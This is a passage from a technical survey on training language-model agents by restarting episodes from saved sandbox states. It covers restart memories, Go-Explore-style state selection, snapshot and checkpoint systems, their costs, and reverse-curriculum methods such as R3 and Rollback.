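Go-Explore finishes exploring before it trains a policy, unless it uses a policy to return. In *Exploring Restart Distributions*, Tavakoli, Levdik and colleagues (2018) train the policy from the start and change only where some of its episodes begin. During training, the agent saves the states it visits to a restart memory. In their experiments, about 10% of training steps came from episodes that began at saved states, and the rest from episodes with ordinary starts.

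They tried three rules for choosing a saved state. The uniform rule gives every recent state the same chance. The prioritised rule favours states where the agent's prediction of future reward turned out to be wrong. If δᵢ is the size of the error at state *i*, the chance of choosing that state is

*P*(*i*) = (δᵢ + ε)^α / Σₖ (δₖ + ε)^α,

where ε is a small constant that keeps every state in play and α sets how strongly errors count. With their setting of α = 0.4, a state with ten times the error is about 2.5 times as likely to be chosen. The episodic rule keeps the episodes with the highest total reward and picks states from those.

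On an easy running task with frequent rewards, the uniform and prioritised rules helped slightly. On a much harder task, making a simulated humanoid walk without falling, both helped considerably, and the uniform rule did better than the prioritised one. Tavakoli and colleagues tested the episodic rule on a task where a robot arm earned a reward only for throwing a ball into a target area. With ordinary training, the agent learned nothing useful in 80% of runs. With the restart memory, all 42 runs reached a success rate of just under 50%. But the researchers kept only those runs in which the arm had hit the target by luck within the first 50,000 steps, which was about one in ten. The memory helped the agent build on a rare success but did not make the first success more likely.

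Prediction errors could be a good guide to late faults. If a database agent's predicted reward is high and its connection then fails, the prediction error at that step is large, and the prioritised rule would often return the agent to just before the failure. However, this rule needs a network that predicts future reward, which GRPO doesn't use. The episodic rule needs only total rewards, but when every attempt scores 0 or 1, it can do little more than separate successes from failures.

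Starting episodes from saved states can also distort what the agent learns, because a network with limited capacity may improve at those states and get worse at the ones that matter in the real task. Tavakoli and colleagues reduce this risk by still starting some episodes from the original start states and by using a network large enough to learn both.

### Letting a language model choose the state

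Choosing where to return by counting visits works when rarely visited states tend to be useful, but in a software project many of them are unusual but not useful. *Intelligent Go-Explore* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2024) instead uses GPT-4 to pick the most promising state from a list of archived states, choose the actions to try from there, and decide which new states are interesting enough to keep.

An ablation tested how much each of the model's decisions mattered by removing the model from one decision at a time. In a grid world where the agent had to put one object next to another, the full system succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 48% when states were chosen at random and 24% when actions were. In a text-based cooking game, success fell from 92% to 76% with random states and to 0% with random actions. Choosing states at random made almost no difference in an arithmetic puzzle that takes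 only three steps. The grid world and cooking game had 25 runs per setting, so their figures are uncertain by 10 to 20 percentage points, but good actions mattered more than good starting points in all three tasks.

Kim and Hwang (2025), in *Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems*, point out that "most promising" is a vague instruction. Their system keeps the five best trajectories in full and asks a language model to find the places where several good attempts got stuck. A late fault would show up in an archive as such a place, which many attempts reach and few get past. On ten text adventure games, with 1,000 steps each, their system scored higher than their own implementation of Intelligent Go-Explore on seven, the same on one and slightly lower on two. On *Zork I*, it averaged 73 points, compared with 44 for Intelligent Go-Explore.

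In their experiments, returning to saved states did not always help. An agent that played twenty 50-step episodes from the beginning of *Zork I* scored 48, slightly more than Intelligent Go-Explore. On *Deephome*, the same agent scored 11 and Intelligent Go-Explore scored 71. Each score is an average of only three runs, but the large gap on *Deephome* is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Fresh retries against snapshots

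Graviet and Shah tested Go-Explore's central idea on coding agents in *Returning to Development States* (October 2026). They saved full snapshots of the agent's sandbox, including files, databases and running programs. When an attempt failed, their system chose a snapshot from that attempt, restored it and started a new agent there with an empty context, instead of starting again from the beginning.

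Both approaches used Claude Haiku 4.5 and the same budget of one million tokens, the fragments of text whose number largely determines what a model costs to run. The retry approach divided the budget among three fresh attempts. The branching approach used it for one initial attempt (the root) and up to two continuations from its snapshots. Graviet and Shah fixed the comparison in advance and ran it five times on each of five tasks from Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line problems.

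| Task | Solved by fresh retries | Solved by branching |
|---|---|---|
| Set up a multi-branch Git server | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Extract data from a compiled program | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Fix a crash in custom memory code | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Reproduce code from an image | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Edit a very large text file | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Total | 17 of 25 | 6 of 25 |

Retrying did better on all five tasks. That is a small sample, since all five would favor the same approach about one time in 16 even if the two were equally good. The researchers also chose tasks that the model sometimes solved in a single attempt, so a fresh try had a reasonable chance of success. Graviet works at Daytona, which makes the sandboxes, so the result at least runs against the company's interest.

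In four of the 25 runs, the root failed but a continuation branched from it succeeded. In a follow-up on the compiled-program task, continuations rescued 67% of failed roots, while independent retries succeeded 38% of the time. On a task that involved writing a text-matching pattern for log files, continuations rescued only 13%.

Graviet and Shah also tested what a saved state has to contain. On the compiled-program task, a new agent given only the changed files, or a replay of the earlier commands, succeeded in all four runs. They then built a task in which earlier progress was stored in a database outside the code repository. They stopped the task partway through and gave new agents 200,000 tokens to finish it. Agents that started from the full snapshot succeeded in four of five runs. Agents that started with a patch of the code changes failed all five, as did agents that started from scratch.

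The successful agents needed only 21,000 to 41,000 tokens. In the one failure from a snapshot, the database was present, but the agent read the remaining change, started the server and declared the task complete without applying the change. Graviet and Shah designed this task around the database, so the result shows that a patch can omit essential progress, but not how often that happens in ordinary work.

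### Why branching lost

Branching splits one token budget between the root and its continuations, which can leave every attempt short of tokens. Many continuations ran out before they finished a repair. If at least one of three independent attempts succeeds 68% of the time, each attempt alone succeeds roughly 32% of the time. Branching succeeded 24% of the time, so a root with up to two continuations apparently did no better than a single fresh attempt.

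Snapshots also preserve mistakes. If the root snapshot contained a plausible but wrong solution, the new agent often edited around it without reconsidering it. An attempt from scratch at least gets another chance to make the original decision correctly.

Even when the saved work was sound, the new agent inherited the machine without the previous agent's reasoning, so it had to work out again how the project was organized and what the previous agent had been trying to do. One continuation that Graviet and Shah examined used about 190,000 tokens over 26 steps, while a successful fresh attempt used about 90,000 over 11.

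Finally, the system was poor at choosing which snapshot to restore. It ranked snapshots by signs of activity, such as file edits and test runs, which are easy to detect but are weak evidence that the work is correct. Early versions even treated installing a package, or the agent's claim to have finished, as strong evidence of progress.

A different design can avoid much of this. *SWE-Replay* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) also resumes coding attempts in the middle, but it restores the record of earlier steps along with the files, so the agent knows what has been done and why. It discards attempts whose final code breaks existing tests, which removes some of the saved mistakes. After the first attempt, each of the remaining nine has an even chance of starting from scratch. On 500 real software problems, this solved 0.2 to 2.2 percentage points more than ten fresh attempts did and cost 11% to 17% less.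 The gain with the strongest model was a single problem, so the cost saving is the more convincing result.

Choosing the step well still mattered. On a subset of 50 problems, Ding and Zhang's system solved 60% when it favoured steps that had explored unusual files and involved a lot of reasoning, 56% when it chose steps at random, and 54% when a language model scored them. The two-point difference is only one problem, so the language model probably did about as well as random selection, but its scoring more than doubled the cost.

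Notes can also help an agent that returns to an earlier state. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen et al., 2026) attaches to each saved state a description of it and a summary of earlier attempts from there. When a game ends badly, the agent reads these notes and decides where to resume. Within 100 steps, it scored 15 times as high as an agent without saved states on a Mario game, and 1.4 times as high on Flappy Bird and a simplified Minecraft. Returning to saved states accounts for only part of the gain, since a version that saved states but never returned to them also beat the ordinary agent. This may be because saving altered the games' timing.

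### From search to training

Graviet and Shah searched at test time without changing the model's weights. The aim was to solve the task at hand, and the model retained none of its discoveries afterwards. Intelligent Go-Explore, Ding and Zhang's method, and the saved states of Guo and colleagues work the same way. Training aims to make the updated policy do better from the original start, which none of these experiments measured. The score of 17 to 6 is therefore weak evidence about whether restarts make good training material.

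The budget problem should be less severe in training. A trainer generates full attempts anyway and can save states from them, so the tokens used to generate the root produce training data as well as a starting point. One saved state can also be the starting point for a group of eight attempts instead of two. Each attempt still needs enough tokens to finish, or a good repair will receive no reward.

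Saved states that contain a mistake can be useful if the agent can sometimes repair it. If each continuation succeeded at the 67% rescue rate that Graviet and Shah measured, about 96% of groups of eight would contain both successes and failures. At their 13% rate, about 67% would. A 13% rescue rate is poor for search, but it still gives GRPO successes and failures to compare in most groups. If the mistake can't be repaired, every continuation fails and the agent learns nothing from the group.

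Selecting starting states also gets easier, because a trainer can run several attempts from a saved state and keep that state only if the outcomes are mixed, as Florensa and colleagues did. Graviet and Shah's system had to commit its budget before any such outcomes were available. Unless the trainer restores the agent's context along with the machine's state, the agent still lacks an understanding of the earlier work. It then practises taking over unfamiliar work, which is a different skill from continuing its own.

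The database test applies most directly. In the running example, the half-changed database lies outside the code repository. If a trainer restored the agent's code edits with a patch and rebuilt everything else from scratch, the database would be intact again, and the agent would practise a task that no longer contained the fault.

Archived states can also serve as training goals instead of starting points. *State2State* (2026) explores an environment, often with random actions that require no language model, and collects the states it reaches. It then trains a language-model agent to reach those states, using a simple rule to check whether the agent's state matches the target. This training updates the agent's weights and needs no human-written tasks, but it doesn't start the agent from the collected states, as practice on a late fault would require.

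## Saving and restoring an agent's sandbox

To start an episode just after step 40, a trainer has to rebuild everything that the agent's next action could depend on. For the database agent, that means four things:

- the model's context;
- the files, including installed packages, build products and the database's own data as well as the edited code;
- the memory of running programs, such as the web server that the agent started for its tests and the terminal session it types into;
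- outside services, such as a database or package server on another machine.

Leaving one of these out often makes the rest of the run fail. In *Crab*, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) took 50 command-line tasks that an agent had already solved, crashed the sandbox once at a random point in each, and restored only part of the state. They then replayed the remaining commands from the original run. 6% of the tasks succeeded when they restored only the context, and 48% when they also restored the files.

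Unlike a recording, a live model can notice damage and try to repair it. With a live model in control, success rose to 28% when only the context was restored. When the files were restored too, it was 34%, compared with 48% for the recording. Wu and colleagues attribute this lower rate to attempted repairs that moved the sandbox even further from its original state. An agent that trains from an incomplete restart may likewise spend its episode on problems that the restore created.

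Some tasks can be resumed from less saved state than others. In a later test on SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, restoring the context and files was enough every time, because those tasks rarely start long-running programs and are scored only on the final code. On Terminal-Bench, it was enough for 28% of tasks with one agent and 42% with another. The database task is closer to Terminal-Bench because its outcome depends on a running server.

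### Saving every part at the same step

Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Belayer*, give a compact definition of what a restart needs. Belayer is a system that lets agent training continue after a crash. If *L*ₖ is the context after step *k*, *F*ₖ the files and *R*ₖ the running programs with their memory, then a consistent prefix is

*P*ₖ = (*L*ₖ, *F*ₖ, *R*ₖ).

All three parts carry the same *k*. Outside services do not appear because Belayer assumes a sandbox that can't write to anything beyond itself.

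Restoring parts of a saved state from different steps can produce a combination that no run would reach. Suppose an agent appends "a" to a file at one step and "b" at the next. If a system restores the file from after the second step but the agent from before it, the agent appends "b" again and the file reads "abb". Wu and colleagues use this example to explain a risk in their system, Crab, which saves files more often than it saves the agent program. After a restore, the outdated agent repeats its old requests to the model, and Crab answers them from a log until the agent has caught up with the files.

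Files and memory can also become inconsistent. If a trainer restores the files but leaves the programs running, the programs' memory still contains file contents that are no longer on disk. The reward would then reflect how well the agent coped with the mismatch.

Belayer avoids mismatches by saving only between actions. It waits for the current command to return, freezes every process in the sandbox, copies the files and memory, and marks the snapshot as usable only when both copies are complete. If a crash interrupts the copying, Belayer restores from the previous snapshot. Zhou and colleagues tested this by crashing scripted runs at 593 arbitrary moments. Every run ended with the same files and memory as an uninterrupted one, although 63 had to start over because they had no snapshot yet. The scripts had only six actions each, so the test checks the mechanism but provides little evidence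 about long, messy agent runs.

Because saves happen between actions, a trainer can't restart in the middle of one. In the running example, at step 41, the connection fails halfway through the script. The snapshot taken after that step contains the half-changed database and the error message. A trainer who restarts from the snapshot taken after step 40, which contains neither, has to inject the failure.

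In Planarian, Guo and colleagues deliberately do not rewind the context, so the agent still remembers the abandoned attempt after a rollback. This makes sense when the aim is to solve one task, but in training it would tell the agent about later events that it could not have known about when it first reached step 40. To let the agent practice on the original situation, a trainer has to restore *L*₄₀ exactly.

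### Five ways back to a state

The context is text, so saving it is cheap. The methods below differ in how they recover the rest.

The simplest method is to replay the recorded actions in a fresh sandbox. This needs no snapshot, but it takes longer when the restart state is later in the task, and a command that installs the latest version of a package may install a different version a week later. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaBox*, measured an average of 14.2 seconds to return to a state by replay during tree searches over software bugs. Repeating earlier actions took about half of that time, and restarting the agent's program and reloading its indexes took most of the rest.

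A code patch is small and quick to apply, and version-control tools such as Git can generate it automatically. But agents also install packages, compile programs and start servers, and a patch that records only source code leaves those changes out. Agents may need them to continue, as in the earlier experiment where they failed to finish a database task from a patch.

File-system layers recover all the files. The system makes the current files read-only and places an empty writable layer on top. When the agent edits a file, the change goes into the new layer and the old version stays underneath. To restore the earlier state, the system discards the new layer. This method is fast because saving copies almost nothing, but it loses all running programs. The trainer would then have to restart the database server, as after a power cut.

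A process checkpoint saves the state of running processes, which the layers leave out. The usual tool on Linux is CRIU (Checkpoint/Restore in Userspace), which writes each process's memory to disk, along with details such as which files it has open. It does not save the contents of those files, so Belayer, Crab and Planarian combine it with a snapshot of the files. Checkpoints take longer when there is more memory to save or when more sandboxes save at once. In Wu and colleagues' tests, 16 simultaneous 128-megabyte checkpoints took 1.3 seconds, and 64 simultaneous one-gigabyte checkpoints took 47 seconds.

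The last option is to save and copy a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. This captures everything inside the machine without requiring any knowledge of what the agent did there, but it also copies a lot that is unrelated to the task. When Dong and colleagues restored machines with E2B, a commercial sandbox system, 61% of the time was spent waiting for the agent's program to respond after the machine had resumed.

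| Way back | What it recovers | What it loses | Time to save | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of actions | Whatever the same commands reproduce | Anything that varies between runs | None beyond keeping a log | 14.2 s |
| Code patch (Git) | Tracked source files | Packages, databases, running programs | 0.1–1 s | 0.1–1 s |
| File-system layers (ZFS) | All files | Memory and running programs | Up to 22 ms | Not measured |
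| Process checkpoint with a copy of the files | Files, memory and running programs | Connections to the outside | 0.57 s | 0.61 s |
| Whole virtual machine | Everything inside the machine | Outside services | 0.84–1.07 s | 0.42–0.64 s |

The ZFS time comes from Wu and colleagues. The other times come from Dong and colleagues, who measured all of them except the Git range on the same set of searches. The two groups used different machines, so small differences between their results mean little. Replay takes almost no time until someone needs the state, but restoring it then clearly takes far longer than with any other method.

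### Saving only what changed

Copying a whole sandbox after every step is wasteful because most of it stays the same. In the searches that Dong and colleagues recorded, an average step changed about 12% of the program's memory and 0.005% of the files.

DeltaBox copies only the changes. For files, it adds a new writable layer without interrupting programs that have files open, which ordinary Linux layering does not allow. For memory, it uses forking, the operating system's standard way of duplicating a process. The duplicate shares the original's memory, and the system copies a page (a small block of memory) only when one of the two processes writes to it. DeltaBox keeps the duplicate frozen as a template. To return to a saved step, it switches the file layers back and forks the template again.

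DeltaBox takes 1.86 milliseconds on average to restore a sandbox, compared with 425 for E2B. Templates use memory, so DeltaBox can discard old ones and rebuild the process from a copy on disk, which takes 9.29 milliseconds. One template can start many continuations, which is the most useful feature for training. Dong and colleagues created up to 64 from a single state, taking 0.55 to 5.1 milliseconds each. A GRPO group typically needs only about eight.

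This speed depends on saving less than a full virtual machine snapshot would. All the continuations run inside one machine, and DeltaBox does not save files outside the task's code repository. If the database kept its data outside the repository, returning to step 40 would not undo the half-finished change.

Forking also has trouble with complicated programs, because it duplicates only one of a program's threads (the strands of work it runs in parallel). DeltaBox tries to have the agent's program running a single thread when it forks, and falls back on CRIU when it can't. In *TimeTravelContainer*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system that forks an entire running sandbox, including all its processes and threads. It does this by imitating the Linux kernel inside an ordinary program, so it needs neither administrator rights nor changes to the real kernel.

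In tests on chip-design software, which can hold tens of gigabytes in memory, TimeTravelContainer cloned a session in 1.03 seconds, compared with 86.5 seconds for saving the tool's state to files and loading it again. Clones running side by side used 31% to 72% less memory because they shared the memory they had not changed. TimeTravelContainer can also move an idle clone's private memory to disk and load it back piece by piece when the clone resumes. That would suit an archive of restart states, most of which sit unused at any given time.

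CRIU also has to copy all of a program's memory the first time it saves after each restore. Normally it can save just the memory that has changed since its last checkpoint, but after a restore the kernel marks all of the memory as changed, and a safety check in CRIU also requires a full copy. Planarian clears those marks before the restored programs start running and adjusts the recorded time of the old checkpoint so that the safety check passes. With 8 gigabytes of memory in use, its first save after a rollback was 11 times as fast as CRIU's. Across administration, build and database tasks, saving with Planarian after every tool call or database request added 1% to 3% to the completion time, whereas full copies added 20% on the administration tasks and 59% on the build tasks.

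### Choosing when to save

Many steps need no snapshot because they leave the sandbox unchanged, such as reading a file or listing a directory. However, these steps are difficult to recognise. In the runs that Wu and colleagues studied, 60% of tool calls were shell commands, and a command such as "run this script" does not show what the script will do.

Crab therefore decides what to save from a command's effects rather than its wording. A monitor in the kernel records which files the command wrote, which processes outlived it and which memory they changed. It does not count processes that end before the step does. Depending on the agent and benchmark, 70% to 87% of steps needed no save and at most 8% needed a full one. Wu and colleagues checked 2,063 steps by hand and found that the monitor had missed no lasting change. In about 2% of the steps without a lasting change, it had reported an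 unnecessary file change.

The remaining saves can run while the agent waits for the model, since the sandbox is idle then. For the agents in this study, a typical wait lasted between 1.8 and 3.7 seconds. Crab starts the save when the agent sends its request and holds back the model's reply if the save has not finished. With 64 sandboxes on one machine, 95% of tasks lost less than half a percent of their running time to saving. By contrast, with 96 sandboxes on one machine, a full save after every step made one agent's tasks take almost four times as long.

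Belayer decides after each step whether a save is worth the delay. If *p* is the chance of a crash during a step and *C* is the number of seconds of unsaved work, the expected benefit of saving is

*B* = *p* × *C*.

Belayer saves while the model is replying, so a save delays the agent only if it takes longer than the reply. With a 1% chance of a crash and 300 seconds of unsaved work, the expected loss without saving is 3 seconds, so Belayer saves if the estimated delay is 3 seconds or less. On a slow hard disk, saving after every action increased running time by 277%, while this rule increased it by 22%. On a solid-state drive, the increases were 12.5% and 2.1%.

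The rule saves where a crash would waste the most work, which may not be just before a database failure. To use the rule to collect restart states, a trainer would have to replace *p* × *C*, its measure of benefit, with an estimate of how useful a state is for practice, based for instance on how often earlier attempts failed there.

Agents that attempt the same task in parallel often begin with the same commands, so *TVCACHE* (Vijaya Kumar, Kataria and colleagues, 2026) stores the results of tool calls and reuses them. It reuses a result only if the agent's entire history of tool calls matches an earlier one, because matching the command alone could return a file's old contents after the agent has edited it. If only the beginning of the history matches, TVCACHE looks for a sandbox saved at the last matching call and runs the remaining calls there. It saves a sandbox only after calls that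 take longer to repeat than the snapshot takes to store and load.

Tool calls took between 7% and 43% of the time in the three training workloads that Vijaya Kumar and colleagues measured. The cache answered up to 70% of calls and made the median call up to 6.9 times as fast, with no loss of reward during training. It has a drawback for practice on late faults, because an identical history guarantees an identical result only if the commands are deterministic. If a connection failed once in ten attempts but the first attempt got through, the cache would give every later attempt with the same history a working connection.

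### What eight continuations cost

We can estimate how much a restart saves from published timings. He and colleagues, whose training method branches from the middle of runs, report the time for one snapshot and the length of an average run in three environments. These include WebShop, a simulated online shop, and ALFWorld, a household simulated in text.

Suppose a trainer wants eight continuations from a point 80% of the way through a run, which in the running example is just after step 40 of 50. Suppose also that every step takes the same time. On SWE-bench, a full run takes 182 seconds and a snapshot 1.92 seconds, and each continuation covers the last 20%, or 36.4 seconds:

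182 + 1.92 + 8 × 36.4 ≈ 475 seconds.

Eight full runs would take 8 × 182 = 1,456 seconds.

| Environment | One snapshot | One full run | One run plus eight continuations | Eight full runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 42 ms | 11.4 s | 29.7 s | 91.2 s |
| ALFWorld | 138 ms | 9.1 s | 23.8 s | 72.8 s |
| SWE-bench | 1.92 s | 182 s | 475 s | 1,456 s |

The restarts cut the total by about two thirds in all three environments. On SWE-bench, they would break even if the restart point were only about 13% of the way into the run.

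These totals leave out the time to restore the snapshot, which He and colleagues do not report. On SWE-bench, each restore would have to take about two minutes to cancel the time saved. Eight restores would add 3 to 5 seconds at the speed of the virtual machines in the earlier table, or just under 2 minutes if each restore replayed the actions in 14.2 seconds. The model also has to process the restored context again before it can continue. Zhou and colleagues found this overhead fairly low, but they measured it with a small model on school-level mathematics problems, whose contexts are much shorter than a coding agent's.

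Restarting from a saved state reduces total computing time, but it can take longer from start to finish. With enough machines, a trainer could run eight full attempts in parallel and finish in 182 seconds. The continuations can't begin until the first run reaches the restart point, and if the trainer lets that run finish first, the whole procedure takes about 220 seconds.

The two options also don't give the agent the same practice. In the running example, where a run has a 13% chance of reaching step 40, reaching it eight times would take about 62 full runs, or more than three hours of computing time at SWE-bench speed. Reaching it once and continuing from there eight times would take just under half an hour on average.

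The estimate also depends on the trainer knowing in advance which step to save. The 4.2% overhead He and colleagues report for SWE-bench matches four snapshots per run, but their algorithm chooses its branch points only after the run has finished. Such a system must either save more states than it uses or rebuild the chosen ones by replay. If their agent made all 25 tool calls it is allowed, saving after each one would take 48 seconds in total, about a quarter of the run. If three quarters of the steps changed nothing, as Wu and colleagues found on SWE-bench, skipping them would cut the total to about 12 seconds, and most of that could overlap with the model's replies.

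Measured savings from branching are similar. When Wu and colleagues branched training runs from randomly chosen intermediate points, they needed 40% fewer tokens with one branch per run and 64% fewer with five.

### How a restored state differs from the original

The analysis by He and colleagues assumes that an action taken from a restored state leads to the same outcomes, with the same probabilities, as it would from the original state. This can be nearly true inside a sandbox, but it fails where the state depends on something the snapshot does not contain.

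If a trainer saves a state in the afternoon and restores it the next morning, the sandbox's clock jumps forward many hours between two commands. Timeouts expire and scheduled jobs start. A login token that was valid for an hour no longer works, so the agent gets an authentication error that didn't occur in the original run. The trainer can prevent this error by issuing new credentials after each restore, though this changes the state slightly.

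Network connections cause similar trouble because each has two ends. Belayer does not guarantee anything about connections whose other end lies outside the snapshot. DeltaBox keeps its connections to the language model in a separate process that it never rolls back, because a restored copy could hold a connection that the other side has closed. If the database agent's script holds an open connection to a server on another machine, the restore may break that connection before the script has changed anything. The agent would then practise on a broken connection, as the trainer intended, but the hard part of the problem would be missing because the database would be intact. Running the server inside the sandbox avoids this, because the snapshot can then include both ends.

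A full memory snapshot includes the internal state of any random number generator, and the crash tests by Zhou and colleagues confirmed that this state survives a restore. Eight continuations from the same snapshot therefore begin with the same sequence of random numbers. If a simulated server fails whenever the next number is below 0.1, it may fail in all eight continuations or in none. This is useful for comparing different responses to the same fault, but not for practising on varied faults. After a restore of files alone, programs start afresh and usually pick new random seeds.

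Data on outside services is the hardest to restore. If the agent deletes customer records from a remote database, restoring the sandbox doesn't bring them back. Planarian handles this for databases by sending every request through an intermediary that records how to undo it. The intermediary copies the rows a request will affect before the change, and afterwards records which rows the request added. A rollback applies the undo steps in reverse order. The intermediary rejects any request it can't undo. On 50 database tasks, this and the sandbox snapshots together added 3% to the running time.

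Undoing the agent's own changes restores the original data only if nobody else has changed it in the meantime. It also works for only one continuation at a time, because eight continuations sharing a remote database would overwrite one another's changes. Planarian therefore blocks forked sandboxes from using the intermediary unless the service can create separate branches of its data, as some newer databases can. For group-based training, the simplest solution is to run a private copy of the service inside each sandbox.

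Finally, the infrastructure can fail while the agent is working. In one run, Zhou and colleagues made the sandbox run out of memory, a fault unrelated to the task. The agent received the error message as ordinary output and mistook it for a memory problem in the code it was supposed to fix. It changed its next action accordingly and did not find the real bug.

Such accidents become more likely over longer runs. When Zhou and colleagues gave each step a 0.5% chance of an infrastructure fault, about 9% of runs had one, and the agent's validation results changed visibly during training. In a separate test with a 1% chance of a crash at each step, restarting every affected run from the beginning made collecting runs take 49% longer on average, compared with 1.5% longer when Belayer restored the latest snapshot and the model continued from there.

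Belayer hides these crashes from the agent by restoring both its context and the sandbox to the same earlier step. This is appropriate for a crashed container, but the agent is supposed to see the broken connection at step 41. The two can produce similar error messages, so a trainer who injects faults has to record which errors were intended and exclude them from automatic recovery.

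## Reverse curricula for language-model agents

Researchers first applied reverse curricula to language models on written reasoning, where returning to an intermediate state takes almost no work. A half-written solution is only text, so the trainer can restore it by putting that text into the model's context.

### Starting partway through a written solution

In *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, Xi, Chen and colleagues (2024) took correct written solutions to problems in maths, logic and reading comprehension. They chose five or six starting points in each solution, usually at line breaks. At first the model received the question and most of the solution, wrote the rest, and earned a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. In later stages it received less of the solution, and in the last stage only the question.

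With the 7-billion-parameter model Llama 2, this staged version averaged 62.8% over eight sets of problems, compared with 61.5% for ordinary reinforcement learning and 60.2% for supervised training on the solutions. The gain was small, and it came with forgetting, which the corridor example assumed would not happen. On school-level maths problems, the model's performance dropped whenever the start moved back. Xi and colleagues suspect that it had overfitted to simple patterns in the early stages.

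The final method, R3, therefore trains on all the starting points together and averaged 65.6%. About two thirds of its gain over ordinary reinforcement learning appeared only when training no longer followed the backward order.

Order mattered far more in Pommerman, where agents that began at random points learned almost nothing, probably because the first success is harder to find there. A model with only supervised training solved 42% of the school maths problems from the beginning, so it had plenty of successes to learn from. A strict backward order should help most when the success rate from the original start is close to zero.

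Starting from text prefixes also saves a lot of computation. *RPO* (2026) caches earlier reasoning and has the model write only the last part of each solution, which cuts the tokens generated during rollouts by about 95%. Training time fell by 90% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and by 72% for one with 7 billion, with performance comparable to training on full solutions. The savings for agents will be smaller, because the effects of their earlier steps must also be reproduced in a sandbox.

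### When the earlier steps changed a sandbox

In *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rebuild an agent's sandbox by replaying an earlier attempt. They feed the model's saved responses through the same software that would execute new ones, and the current policy then takes over.

The saved text for all the restart states in use takes up at most about 16 megabytes. Replay also saves time because the model doesn't have to regenerate the earlier steps. In experiments on software bugs, an average training update took 12% less time with a 14-billion-parameter model and 9% less with a 32-billion-parameter one.

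Zhu and colleagues saw no failures caused by replay, but they warn that tools with varying results could cause some. The database agent's broken connection is one example. The saved run might include the failure at step 41 and the repair that followed, but on replay the connection would probably hold. The script would then finish, and the saved repair commands would run on a database that needed no repair. To restart after a chance fault, a trainer has to restore a snapshot or inject the same fault at the same point.

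Like Salimans and Chen, Zhu and colleagues exclude the replayed actions from training. They do so by leaving them out of the loss, the quantity that training reduces:

loss = −Σᵢ *A*ᵢ × Σₜ log π(*a*ᵢₜ | *s*ᵢₜ), with the inner sum only over *t* ≥ *t*₀.

Here *A*ᵢ is the advantage of attempt *i*, π(*a*ᵢₜ | *s*ᵢₜ) is the probability the policy gives the *t*-th token it wrote, and *t*₀ is the first token after the restart. Without this mask, if an agent restarted after step 40 and then mishandled the connection, training would also make it less likely to repeat the forty sound steps before the restart.

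### Rollback from a verified success

Alibaba's Rollback curriculum applies the backward order to agents that work in a terminal. *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on the company's open model ROME, introduced it as "chunk-level initialized resampling". Li, Wang and He (2026) gave it the shorter name in *Save, Load and Learn*. A chunk is everything the model writes between one interaction with the environment and the next, normally some reasoning followed by a tool call. In the running example, each chunk is one step.

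The method starts from a trajectory that a checker has verified as successful, which can come from the model or a stronger teacher. The trainer executes all but the last chunk, and the current policy attempts the rest. Once the policy can finish from there, the restart state moves to an earlier chunk. Li and colleagues say this continues until the agent can reliably solve the whole task from its original start. Their rule for moving the restart state back is qualitative, unlike the fixed thresholds of Salimans and Chen or Tao and colleagues.

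The reasoning behind Rollback is that a few decisions settle the outcome of most long tasks. Let *q*ₖ be the current policy's success rate when it takes over after the first *k* chunks of the expert trajectory. *Let It Flow* calls chunk *f* crucial if

*q*(*f* − 1) is significantly lower than *q*(*f*).

In the running example, the agent succeeds 63% of the time when it takes over after a correct response to the broken connection, and 16% when it has to respond itself. Starting one step earlier only lowers the rate to 15%, so the crucial step is the response at step 41 rather than the step before it. Comparing success rates this way can reveal a late fault that the agent handles badly, but only if the expert trajectory contains the fault.

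The simplest version, Sequential Rollback, visits the chunks one at a time from last to first. The Alibaba team tracked its training on a single hard task where ordinary training produced only failures. The success rate under Rollback fell whenever the start moved back past a crucial chunk. After about 75 training updates, the agent began to outperform the ordinarily trained one in tests from the original start.

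Sequential Rollback is slow when the crucial chunk comes early. If the only difficulty were the port number at step 6 of 50, the trainer would work through 44 later starting points before reaching it. A second version, Parallelized Initialization, picks several starting points along the trajectory, evenly or at random, and trains from all of them at once. Each point gets fewer attempts, but the team found this version more efficient on its tasks. The advantage is smaller for late faults because Sequential Rollback starts near the end of the task.

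When every attempt from a crucial point fails, there is no success to reinforce. The trainer then adds an imitation term that teaches the model to reproduce the expert's chunks up to and including the crucial one. Zhu and colleagues would mask most of these chunks, but imitation makes the expert's actions more likely because the expert succeeded, regardless of how the new attempt turns out.

Rollback also comes with a way of giving late steps more credit. Each chunk's share of the final reward *R* is

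*G*ₖ = γ^Δ × *R*,

where Δ is the number of chunks between chunk *k* and the end, and γ is a number no greater than 1. With γ = 0.95, step 41 of a successful 50-step run would get 63% of the reward and step 1 about 8%. This suits a late fault in the strict sense. It suits an early mistake that surfaces late rather badly, because the decision that mattered gets the least weight.

There is little evidence for Rollback itself. On a small set of training tasks, Parallelized Initialization raised the success rate early in training, on the hardest task and in tests, but *Let It Flow* shows these comparisons as learning curves and does not state the size of the gains. ROME, which has 30 billion parameters, solved 57.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified and 24.7% of those in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Those scores also reflect over a million training trajectories and several other stages of training,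 so they are weak evidence of what Rollback contributed.

### Learning from the agent's own successes

When no teacher is available, a trainer can wait for the agent to succeed by chance. *CRPS* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) stores these successes in a buffer and starts new attempts from states late in them. A controller adjusts the restart depth to the agent's current ability so that the outcomes stay informative. On household tasks in ALFWorld and shopping tasks in WebShop, this method beat both ordinary GRPO and plain reuse of old successes, and it produced fewer groups with identical outcomes.

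The buffer, like the episodic restart memory of Tavakoli and colleagues, lets the agent learn more from each success but does not make the first success more likely.

Distance from the end is only a rough guide to difficulty, which a trainer can measure more directly. In *Not Too Hard, Not Too Easy*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model and an attached smaller network, which repeatedly revises an answer, to solve Sudoku puzzles and mazes. They let the system work on a puzzle, recorded its intermediate answers, and measured how much the error in each one shrank over the next few revisions. They then resumed training from the answer whose reduction in error was closest to a chosen target.

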